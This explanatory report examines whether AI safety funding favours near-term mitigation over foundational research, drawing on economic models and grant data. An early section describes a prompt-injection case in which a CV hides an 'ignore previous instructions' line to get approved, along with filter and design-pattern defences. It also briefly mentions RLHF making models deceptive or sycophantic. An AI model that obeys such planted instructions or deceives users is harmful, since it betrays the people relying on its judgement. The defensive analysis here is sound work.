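# Which AI Safety Work Gets Funded and Adopted: Near-Term Mitigation and Foundational Research

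## What mitigation and foundational work are, and who pays for them

AI safety research is work on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through their own faults or through misuse. Part of it deals with failures already visible today, such as a chatbot that explains how to commit a crime once a user rewords the request. Another part looks for theories or ways of building systems that would explain or rule out a whole class of failures, and it may take years to produce results or never produce any. Critics of the field's incentives claim that visible near-term fixes get funded and adopted at the expense of this slower work.

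*Mitigation* is work that lowers the rate or the harm of a known failure in a current system. *Foundational work* is work on theory, basic understanding or system design that aims to remove or explain a whole class of failures, usually with a distant or uncertain payoff. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the companies that build the most capable AI, makes the familiar claim that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety to an inefficient degree. The claim in this report is different, because mitigation and foundational work are both safety work. A company could put revenue first in this way and still divide its safety budget sensibly between the two.

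### Two defences against prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an AI system reads contains instructions that the system then follows. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The model may well comply because, as David C explains, language models have no separate channels for instructions and data. They take in one run of text and predict what comes next.

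One defence is to screen text before an AI agent reads it. An agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions as well as writing. In the set-up that *RAISED* (2026) describes, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a classifier, scores any text a tool returns. A classifier here is a small model that sorts text into safe and suspect. If the safety score falls below 0.5, a short notice replaces the whole text before it reaches the agent. A developer can add such a filter in an afternoon without changing the agent, and can count what it blocks, but an attacker who fools both the classifier and the agent still gets through.

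*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to limit what a fooled model can do, without making the model any harder to fool. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Under one pattern, before opening the calendar, the agent fixes its plan to read today's entries and email them to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry then can't add a step or change the recipient, though it can still corrupt the body of the email. A stricter pattern splits the work between a model that plans and uses tools without ever reading untrusted text and a second model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries results between them.

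Security engineers call this approach secure by design because the builder makes a class of attack impossible instead of trying to catch attacks one by one. The constraints make an agent less useful, since it cannot take on arbitrary tasks, and they do not fix the underlying confusion. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries in a way that stops the database from ever treating a user's input as a command. He doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix.

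### Two approaches to alignment

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers or users intend. One well-known fault is sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a user's mistaken belief when it should hold to the truth. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to train it away, along with nine other known faults. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score from three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests of the fault. For each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

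$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved got zero. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they have public benchmarks. They contrast these faults with problems such as scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check), which have no comparable score to improve.

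Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, work on the question of when training produces the intended aims at all. Developers seldom manage to write down exactly what they want, so they train on a stand-in. A self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers may improve its average score by predicting routine trips better while it gets worse at rare hazards. The authors replace the single stand-in with a whole population $T$ of requirements. Each requirement consists of a measure of loss $\ell$, a distribution of situations $D$, and a highest acceptable loss $\tau$. The aim is a model $h$ that makes the following probability as small as possible:

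$$\Pr_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim T}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\right]$$

This is the chance that the model breaks a randomly chosen requirement. Smoother driving on empty roads cannot make up for hitting obstacles, because exceeding a requirement does not lower this chance.

Alignment then becomes a question of generalisation: whether success on the training requirements extends to requirements the model has not met. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is enough to find out. They measure failure by the squared amount by which a loss exceeds its threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate the gap between the training requirements and the whole population to within $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw $8\ln(4/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ fresh requirements and test each on $1/\epsilon$ examples, with an equal number of tests on the training side.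 For a margin of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, that comes to 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 examples in all. A more refined estimator in the same paper needs fewer examples than this one when the margin is small. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture the real intention, and when learning will generalise to new ones. The theorem holds for any model and any population of requirements, though it does not itself make current chatbots less sycophantic.

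### Four properties that the contrast runs together

Filters and safety training differ from secure design and learning theory in four ways, which an argument about incentives needs to keep separate. *Time to payoff* is how long it takes before anyone is safer. *Legibility* is how easily a non-specialist decision-maker, such as an executive or a grant officer, can see and measure the work. The researcher Wei Dai has argued that progress on legible problems can do harm by hastening the release of systems whose less legible problems remain. *Appropriability* is the share of the benefit that the payer can capture. Companies have little reason to pay for benefits that go to others, and Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, derives one resulting shortfall in safety investment by suppliers of language models. *Breadth* is the range of failures that the work covers.

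Work can have some of these properties without the others. The design patterns for agents cover a broad class of attacks, yet developers can use them with today's models. Chen and colleagues' training methods are clearly mitigation, but the team released its code, so its competitors can benefit too.

Three of the largest areas of safety research are even harder to classify. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training then makes the kinds they preferred more likely. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) rate RLHF effective at teaching helpful and harmless behaviour. But they warn that training too hard for human approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic, so RLHF can contribute to one of the faults that mitigation then has to remove.

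Evaluations are systematic tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. They don't fix problems themselves, but other work depends on their measurements, which can be misleading. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. It could eventually provide a general account of why models do what they do. A nearer-term use is in monitors that look for signs of deception inside a running model, which Bengio and colleagues describe as efficient but not yet reliable.

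| | Time to payoff | Legibility | Appropriability | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Short | High: users notice the difference | High for the finished product, low for the published technique | Wide: affects behaviour across tasks |
| Evaluations | Short for a test, long for a science of testing | High, even when the score misleads | High for private tests of one's own model, low for public benchmarks | Narrow for one benchmark, wide for better methods |
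| Interpretability | Short for monitors, long for full explanations | Low: outsiders can rarely check an explanation | Low for published methods | Wide, if it succeeds |

These classifications are rough, and a specialist could reasonably change several of them. Any count of foundational work depends on how the work is classified. An analyst who counts all interpretability as foundational and all RLHF as mitigation will report a different split from one who classifies each project separately.

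### Who pays, and what they get

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, pay for safety work on their own products and get products that fail less often in front of customers and regulators. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company does in-house alignment research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power. It looks to outsiders for conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans, and says that companies like itself have no special advantage in many kinds of inquiry. If that is the reason, a small theory team inside OpenAI would reflect specialisation. However, a company that simply preferred not to pay for theory could give the same explanation, and OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to outside researchers does not settle which is true.

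Customers pay for safety work when they buy products that protect their own systems. David C notes that vendors already sell products against prompt injection, and he warns buyers to distrust any that claim to stop it. A theorem about generalisation has no such market. Venture investors profit only if the young companies they buy shares in grow, so they have reason to look for safety work that somebody can sell. Foundations need no financial return, so they can pay for spillovers, the benefits that go to people who did not pay. Their staff still have to judge proposals they may find hard to assess.

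Governments hope that funding this work will build public confidence. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, an announcement of 20 February 2026, presents alignment research as a way to build trust in technologies that are changing public services and bringing jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also runs a Challenge Fund for academics and non-profit organisations. AISI asks applicants for "clear pathways to impact" and for research that would not happen without the money. These two conditions are hard to meet together, because research that nobody else will fund often lacks a clear path to impact.

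Several of these funders have pooled money in The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 and which offers grants of up to £1 million, sometimes more. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences among the project's backers and puts total funding at £27 million. AISI expected to take new applications in the summer of 2026, but The Alignment Project now says a similar programme is unlikely this year.

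### What would confirm the claim

A piece of research can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. Funders may pay for a project that yields no paper. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have published their design patterns, but that doesn't show how many companies build agents that way. Adoption doesn't prove that a method works, either. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how well these work over the long term. Effective methods can also go unused. David C writes that programmers can properly fix SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s, but that few of the websites at risk had dealt with it when attacks peaked around 2010.

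If foundational work received a tenth of all safety spending, that alone would not show underinvestment. Underinvestment means that moving some money from mitigation to foundational work would do more good, and a budget share doesn't measure the effect of additional money. Shares also change with prices. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. If developers hand mitigation over to such agents, its share of spending could fall even if their priorities stayed the same.

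Nobody knows the right share, either. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that alignment requires a deep scientific understanding of how training data shapes a model's internal structure and its behaviour in new situations. It also discusses the opposing views that such understanding is unnecessary or out of reach. If it is out of reach, modest funding is correct. In a survey that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites, 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted society to give AI safety research more priority or much more, but the question covered safety research as a whole, so the result doesn't show how to divide the funding. When the question's examples included frequent minor harms such as biased decisions, a similar percentage wanted higher priority but fewer chose "much more". That hints at greater concern about rare and grave risks, which mitigation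 and foundational work may both address.

Good foundational projects may also be few. The Alignment Project's first round offers some evidence on this. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. OpenAI says its contribution let the fund support more projects that had already been vetted, so some sound proposals had been waiting for money. Still, most applications did not pass the first screening, and reviewers were judging how promising the projects were, not their results.

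The claim would have stronger support if funders had turned down foundational projects that reviewers rated as highly as the mitigation they funded, or if a change in incentives had altered what researchers chose to study. For mitigation to come "at the expense of" foundational work, it must also take money or people that foundational work would otherwise have had. A company that cancelled its filters might spend the savings on advertising rather than foundational research. For adoption, the best evidence would be a method that works at a tolerable cost but goes unused while weaker, more visible methods spread. The claim would be weaker if funders could not find enough foundational projects worth backing, or if long-run methods had stalled because they did not work.

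## What economic models predict about safety spending

Economists have argued since the late 1950s that companies spend too little on research whose benefits go mostly to other people. The argument also applies to AI safety work. Later models cover what happens when managers can measure only some of the work, and how competition affects how much a company spends on preventing accidents. These models can show which conditions would shift spending towards mitigation, and so what to look for in the records, but they can't show what AI companies actually do.

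### Research that others can use for free

Richard Nelson explained in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) why companies turn down some basic research that would be worth doing. A company pays for research if it expects to earn back more than the cost. But basic research often produces knowledge that helps other researchers, or industries in which the company sells nothing, and the payoff may take many years or never come. The company's expected earnings can therefore be less than the cost even when the research is worth more than that to society.

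Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons to expect too little research. First, research is risky, and nobody can properly insure it, because a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed. Second, research produces information, which a buyer can copy at little cost. Third, any number of people can use the same discovery, so an owner who charges for it excludes some whom it would have cost nothing to serve. Information is also hard to sell because buyers cannot judge what an idea is worth until they have heard it, and by then they have it for free. A small laboratory with a new alignment method would face this problem when it approached a developer.

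Patents help only in part. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason owes something to the discoverer, as does a chemist who tests related metals because of the discovery, and anyone who benefits from what the chemist finds. No patent office could trace all these people. Tracing them is hardest for basic research, whose results are used only in further research, and Arrow expected the shortfall to be largest there. A company could try to profit by keeping its results secret, but that would slow the further research that makes them valuable.

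An illustrative example shows how spillovers and delay combine. Suppose a company can spend 1 (a million pounds, say) on a fix that returns 1.5 to it after a year. It can also spend 1 on foundational work that returns 10 to society after eight years, of which the company captures 20 percent. It discounts future money at 20 percent a year. To the company, the two are worth

$$\frac{1.5}{1.2} = 1.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.2 \times 10}{1.2^{8}} \approx 0.47$$

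Only the fix is worth more than it costs. For society as a whole, at a discount rate of 4 percent, the foundational work is worth $10/1.04^{8}$, or about 7.3.

In this example, the company rejects the project only because both causes are present. It would value the work at 2.3 if it captured the whole benefit but kept its 20 percent discount rate, and at 1.46 if it captured only a fifth but discounted at 4 percent. Both figures exceed the cost. The example also assumes that 10 is an average over success and failure. If 10 is instead what society gets only when the project succeeds, and the chance of success is below about 14 percent, the work is worth less to society than it costs, and a company that declines it may be judging it correctly.

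The economist Lynne Kiesling (2006) objects to the way people often use this theory. She argues that spillovers do not stop a company from paying for something if its own share of the benefit covers its cost: "If others derive benefit and free ride on you, so what?" In the example, foundational work that returned 25 to society would be worth 1.16 to the company, which would then fund it while giving away four-fifths of the benefit. Spillovers still affect how much of the work the company does, because it stops expanding the work once its own gain from a little more no longer covers the cost, even if society's gain still would. Kiesling calls her argument static and goes on to ask how people might behave strategically.

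Arrow also found a bias against major advances that appears even when the inventor has a perfect patent. In another invented example, customers buy $100 - p$ units of an AI service at price $p$, and each unit costs competing suppliers 60, including the cost of accidents. A minor safety advance cuts the cost to 50. Its inventor charges suppliers 10 a unit, the price stays at 60, and the inventor collects 400 on 40 units. A major advance cuts the cost to 10. Its inventor earns the most by charging 45 a unit, which lowers the price to 55 and brings in 2,025 on 45 units. If everyone could use the advances for free, the minor one would be worth 450 to society and the major one 3,250. The inventor therefore collects 89 percent of the benefit from the minor advance but only 62 percent from the major one. The major advance still earns more money, so the bias matters only when that advance is expensive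 to develop. If it cost 2,500, for example, no inventor would fund it even though society would gain from it.

Nearly half a century after his article, Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, still agreed with most of his early work but wanted to change two things that matter here. He and Arrow had treated uncertainty as though a company could attach a probability to each outcome, but in many real cases nobody had imagined the path that research eventually took. A manager comparing the fix with the foundational work cannot look up the 10, the eight years or the 20 percent, and whoever proposes the fix can usually produce better figures.

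Nelson had also assumed that basic researchers pay little attention to practical problems, but his study of the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and trying to explain why led Shockley to new theory about semiconductors. Nelson writes that by far the largest part of modern science is in fields defined by their practical uses. If AI safety is like this, some foundational work will begin with a mitigation that behaves unexpectedly, and a company that spends heavily on mitigation may find problems that a theorist working alone would not.

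### Rewards for measurable work

Badly designed staff incentives could also lead a company to do too much mitigation, even if it were patient and captured the whole benefit of its research. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Their standard example is a teacher who should both raise test scores and encourage curiosity, but whose school can measure only the scores. If the school pays a bonus for higher scores, the teacher has a reason to spend less time on everything else.

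The same can happen to a safety researcher who divides the week between improving a benchmark score and trying to understand why a model fails. Suppose an additional hour is worth $v_m$ to the employer when the researcher spends it on the measured task and $v_u$ when it goes on the unmeasured one. Each hour that a bonus adds to the measured task displaces $d$ hours of the other. If the researcher does not mind pay that varies, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per measured hour reduces to

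$$\text{bonus} = v_m - d\,v_u$$

With $v_m = 1$ and $v_u = 3$, the best bonus is 0.4 if a measured hour displaces a fifth of an unmeasured hour. If it displaces half an unmeasured hour, the formula gives −0.5, and the employer does better to pay no bonus. When the score is noisy and the researcher dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero than the formula's value.

The result depends on the researcher doing some unmeasured work without a bonus, out of interest or professional pride, and on the two tasks competing for the same time. If improving a benchmark helped the researcher understand the failure, $d$ would be negative and a bonus would encourage both tasks.

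Measurable work does not always win in Holmström and Milgrom's model, because a sensible employer keeps bonuses weak or splits the work into separate jobs. A company can pay one group by results for the measurable work and give the rest to another group on fixed salaries. Unmeasured work gets neglected when an employer or funder strongly rewards the score anyway, perhaps because a board or a regulator asks for numbers. Legibility would then have an effect of its own on which work gets done. Chen and colleagues' preference for faults that already have public benchmarks is reasonable for one experiment, but if everyone in the field chose that way, nobody would work on the unmeasured problems.

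### How much a company should spend on security

The computer-security literature has a model of the mitigation side by itself. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), considered an organisation that would lose $L$ if attackers broke in. Without further spending, the chance of a break-in is $v$. Spending $z$ lowers the chance to $S(z)$. The organisation chooses $z$ to make its net gain as large as possible:

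$$\big[v - S(z)\big]L - z$$

The firm should keep spending until one more pound reduces its expected loss by only one pound. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of curves $S$, this optimal amount is always less than $1/e$, or about 37 percent, of the original expected loss $vL$.

One of their families includes the curve $S(z) = v/(\alpha z + 1)$, where $\alpha$ measures how effective the spending is. With an expected loss of 100 and $\alpha = 0.04$, the best amount to spend is 25, which halves the risk. No other value of $\alpha$ would justify spending more. If $\alpha$ were 0.01 or less, the organisation should spend nothing, because even the first pound would save less than a pound.

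The bound also holds outside those two families, as long as each additional pound removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the pound before it. Let $h$ be the percentage rate at which risk is falling when the organisation stops, at $z^*$. Risk fell at least that fast all the way there, so the risk that remains is at most $v e^{-h z^*}$. At the stopping point the last pound saves a pound, which means $h\,S(z^*)\,L = 1$. Putting the two together gives

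$$z^* \le vL \cdot (h z^*)\,e^{-h z^*} \le \frac{vL}{e}$$

because $x e^{-x}$ is never larger than $1/e$.

The condition suits a filter or a round of safety training, where the first improvements are usually the cheapest, but not a redesign that has no effect until it is complete. If a secure architecture costs 90 and removes the whole expected loss of 100, while spending 89 achieves nothing, an organisation should pay the 90, far above the supposed limit of 37 percent of the expected loss. A security manager who treated that limit as a general rule would wrongly reject the redesign.

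$L$ also covers only the organisation's own loss. Suppose a break-in costs its customers and others four times what it costs the organisation, so that the total expected loss is 500. With the same curve, the best spending for society is about 87, but the organisation still spends 25. In that case even mitigation gets too little money, apart from any shortfall in foundational work.

### A market with one model provider

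Gordon and Loeb studied a single organisation. Tsoy puts the same kind of cost curve into a market to find out how competition and bargaining change the amount that companies spend on safety. In this market, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The chatbot saves each agency money, but it sometimes misbehaves, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency is then fined or its reputation suffers.

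Events happen in a fixed order. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model, an amount $n$ that Tsoy measures in pieces of training data. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access. Each firm then decides how much safety training $k$ to add for its own use, and finally the firms choose how much to sell. For every unit a firm sells, accidents cost it

$$\frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

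Here $b$ sets the size of the accident cost and $\beta$ sets how quickly training reduces it. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general data carries over to a firm's particular task. If $\rho = 1/2$, 36 units of the provider's data have the same effect as 6 units of the firm's own.

Let $\lambda$ be the cost of a unit of the firm's data, and $A$ the profit a firm loses when its cost per unit sold rises by 1. The firm chooses $k$ to make $Ab/(k+n^\rho)^\beta + \lambda k$ as small as possible. It adds data until the last unit saves only what it costs, which gives

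$$k^* = \max(0,\; k_m - n^{\rho}), \qquad k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

In words, each firm has a target $k_m$ for the total and makes up whatever the provider has left undone. With $k_m = 10$ and $\rho = 1/2$:

| Provider's training $n$ | Worth to each firm $n^{1/2}$ | Firm adds $k^*$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 36 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
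| 144 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Until the provider reaches 100, more training by the provider saves the firms money but makes no customer safer, because the firms cut back by the same effective amount. Above 100, the firms add nothing, so further training by the provider reduces accidents.

Competition raises the firms' target. When a travel agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it takes some business from its rivals. The agency does not count their lost profit, though an industry acting as a single company would. Let there be $m$ firms, and let $\gamma$ run from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm's own gain from a lower cost is larger than the whole industry's gain by a factor of

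$$\frac{2 + \gamma(m-2)}{2 - \gamma}$$

With five firms, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the factor is 2.3. If each firm aims for a total of 10, industry profits would be highest at about 6.5, so competition pushes safety spending above the level that is best for the industry. If we also count customers' gains from cheaper products, the best level in this example is about 10.4, slightly more than the firms choose. If the products were more alike, the firms would exceed that level too.

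Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm accidents do to customers. When an appendix includes this harm, the best level of safety spending does not always rise. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so they sell more. If many accidents would happen regardless of how much training the model received, higher sales mean more of them.

One round of the provider's training helps every firm, so the value of the work grows with the number of customers. But the provider negotiates with each firm separately and keeps only part of the gain. Suppose firms pay by subscription, $\rho$ is again 1/2, and the provider has enough bargaining power to keep half of the gain. It then does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, in the range where firms still add their own. The firms would jointly pay it to do more, but one-to-one negotiations give them no way to do that.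 Every firm still brings itself up to 10 in this range, so the industry loses only money, because all five firms separately pay for work that the provider could have done once. Safety suffers only when the best level for the provider is so high that firms would have nothing to add.

These results provide only limited evidence about foundational work. The provider's training is broader than the firms', but both consist of buying more training data. The model doesn't include new theories, new architectures, or an eight-year wait for a return. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors that fall steadily as training data grows, and excludes catastrophic risks. Within those limits, the model gives a good reason to expect competing companies to spend a lot on mitigation. It also suggests that work serving every customer at once is the part most likely to be underfunded.

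### Exploratory research and the insurance argument

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar distinction for developers, but it also covers the catastrophic risks that Tsoy leaves out. According to the paper, competition does produce some kinds of safety work, such as reducing chatbots' tendency to present invented claims as fact. This tendency causes frequent small accidents and discourages banks and other cautious customers, so a company that solved it would gain a large advantage. For faults like this, safety work is hard to distinguish from ordinary product improvement.

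Rare disasters give customers no such signal. A company that lowers a small and uncertain chance of catastrophe has nothing to show a buyer this year, and a start-up that misses its revenue targets may not survive long enough to benefit from that work. According to the paper, whether a race between companies reduces safety research depends on how the returns to safety research compare with those to other research. The paper argues that they compare badly when the risk is rare.

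After comparing types of accident, the paper uses spillovers to compare types of research. Much safety research improves established methods, such as RLHF and its successors, which developers have refined extensively. Other researchers doubt that refinements will be enough and want systems that are safe by design or have mathematical guarantees, which would require exploration and scientific breakthroughs. The costs of that work come at the start, whether or not it succeeds, and the results are mostly ideas and algorithms, which spread to competitors more easily than machinery does. The paper concludes that "we should strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory work.

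The word "suspect" is appropriate because the paper infers its conclusion from the features of the research rather than measuring its supply. Its evidence of neglect is mainly press reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. Most of this evidence concerns catastrophic risk, which is not the same as foundational work. Testing for dangerous abilities is closer to mitigation, even though the danger is grave.

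The paper proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. This insurer would pay for most of the losses, so it would capture most of the benefit of research that prevented them. Even then, according to the paper, it would probably not fund speculative ways of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' existing products. This admission carries some weight because it limits the proposal's reach and the author works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund the research.

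### Reputation, liability and large firms

Companies also have reasons to pay for safety that a simple spillover argument leaves out. For example, a developer whose product embarrasses its customers will lose them. But this mainly encourages developers to prevent failures that people can see and blame on a particular company. When outsiders cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, all developers share one reputation, and each can leave the work of protecting it to the others.

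*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses the American nuclear industry to show that companies can overcome this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, issues report cards and conducts research. Owners must belong to it to get a policy from the industry's mutual insurer. The paper calls it an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but it came about only after a serious accident and was backed by a federal regulator that could revoke licences. The institute's inspections and report cards cover how existing plants are run. The case shows that a shared reputation can lead companies to fund a great deal of mitigation, but it gives less reason to expect them to fund new reactor designs.

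Legal liability makes a company pay for harm to others, which brings its own loss closer to society's. In the security example, full liability would raise spending from 25 to 87. The effect is weaker when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. According to the insurance paper, which used 2025 figures, the largest listed developers could survive a $20 billion claim and several start-ups might not, though other distortions probably matter more. Changing who is liable may also matter less than lawmakers hope. Tsoy shows that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody's safety spending changes. New liability raises spending when training can prevent most of the accidents, but otherwise it mainly reduces profits, and spending may fall with them.

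Liability is also slow to extend to foundational work, because a court can more easily determine whether a company installed a filter that its competitors used than whether it should have discovered a theory.

The reply most relevant to foundational work is that large companies have more reason to fund it. Nelson noted in 1959 that a company with many products can find a use for an unexpected result. Arrow added that a large corporation with many small projects insures itself against the failure of any one of them, though he called this an imperfect solution. If a few developers serve most of the market, each also captures more of the benefit from making AI safer in general. In the first example, the company declined to fund the foundational work because it captured only 20 percent of the benefit, but it would have broken even at 43 percent.

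Market power can also shift research toward major advances. Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor who licenses it to competing suppliers, because the monopolist was already making a profit. With the earlier numbers, a monopolist would gain 225 from the minor advance and 1,625 from the major one, compared with 400 and 2,025 for the independent inventor. The monopolist has less reason to pay for either, but its disadvantage is proportionally smaller for the major advance. A dominant developer might therefore do less safety research than a competitive industry would, but put a larger share of it into major advances.

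Companies may also pay for basic research without expecting to own the results. AcaWiki's summary of economist Nathan Rosenberg's article *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* lists several motives. A company may need to take part in a research community to keep up with it. Where the government is the main buyer, basic research can signal that a company is competent. Individual researchers may want to do basic research for reasons their employer does not share. All of these motives could apply to a developer that publishes interpretability research, even if others get most of the benefit.

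Size does not guarantee any of this. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) models the rise and fall of the large American corporate laboratory. Universities at first helped these laboratories grow by training their scientists. Later, university research gave rise to start-ups whose inventions were an attractive alternative to in-house research. By analogy, a large AI developer could wait for universities and small laboratories to produce alignment theory, then hire the researchers or buy the company. It would then spend little on in-house foundational work, even if it valued the results highly.

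In *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), Terence Kealey argued that science would do better without government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes his reading of history as wide but selective. Nelson's later objection to the standard theory is more moderate. He came to think that treating universities as a fix for market failure was a distortion, since they have their own traditions and ways of advancing science. In his view, an analyst can learn little from the amount of foundational work inside companies without knowing what universities and public institutes are doing.

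### Predictions that data could test

Arrow suggested estimating the future returns to research from its past returns, but he thought even past returns were formidably hard to calculate. A direct test for underinvestment is therefore unlikely, but the models also make narrower predictions about behaviour.

If delay itself deters investment, companies should be less likely to fund projects with long waits than quicker projects with the same expected benefit, and the effect should be strongest in companies under pressure to earn revenue quickly. A good test would compare projects whose waiting times differ for reasons unrelated to their value, as Budish, Roin and Williams did with cancer drugs. Comparing AI start-ups with large listed developers would be less informative, because they also differ in size and range of products.

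If spillovers affect safety spending, a developer should spend more on methods that work only with its own models than on methods any competitor could copy. It should also fund more open research as its market share grows. Publication records give only some evidence of this, because a company that publishes little may be doing foundational research in secret or not doing any.

The multitask model is easier to test, since benchmarks appear on known dates. If the model is right, researchers should move towards a fault once someone publishes a benchmark for it, and away from similar faults that have none. A test would have to show the same people doing less work on the unmeasured faults, because work on the measured fault could increase just from the growth of the whole field. If work on the unmeasured faults grew too, the two tasks would not be competing for time, and the model would not apply.

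Tsoy's model predicts that firms cut their own safety training when the provider improves its model, and that a provider that charges a subscription trains more than one that charges by the amount of text processed. An analyst could test these predictions with records of what each side spends, but companies rarely publish them. Changes in liability law would be easier to observe. A law that only moved existing liability between provider and customer should change fees but not accident rates.

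Comparing grant-makers with companies can help separate the explanations. If spillovers keep companies from funding foundational work, grant-makers should spend a larger share of their money on it than companies do, since they need no financial return. If grants favour quick, visible results as much as company budgets do, spillovers cannot be the whole cause. Legibility would then be a stronger candidate, since it affects grant officers too. According to Arrow, the economist Charles Hitch argued around 1960 that governments are also biased against risky research.

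## What grant records from foundations and governments show

Some grant-makers pay for foundational work on a large scale. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, awarded $160 million to a single organisation for alignment research with a strong emphasis on theory. Other funders have moved towards work that produces results sooner, and in some programmes they expect a finished product within months.

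### How much money there is

Philanthropic giving to AI safety appears to have roughly tripled in a year. The estimates below date from August 2026 and are based on what funders had disclosed by then.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | For 2025, published grants only |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Growth in the first half of 2026, doubled |
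| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Extrapolation from its early announcements |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Midpoint of a planned $20–40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | For 2026, a guess at an unpublished total |

The five add up to about $505 million for 2025 and $1.65 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides around four-fifths of the 2025 total and three-fifths of the 2026 total. Most of its own money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

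Some of these numbers are very rough. A running total on the website of Longview, which advises wealthy donors, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The $350 million estimate assumes that the second half of 2026 will match the first. The rows can also overlap, because Longview mostly recommends where other people should give, and because grant-makers fund one another. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has started making grants itself.

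The bigger problem for comparing mitigation with foundational work is that the totals mix technical research with policy, training and advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34.3 million to 89 organisations in 2025, of which about $29 million went to organisations working on AI. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the fund, lists liability laws, data centre certification and off-switches among his priorities. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Counting all this money as safety research would overstate funding for both mitigation and foundational work, and the totals can't be divided between the two.

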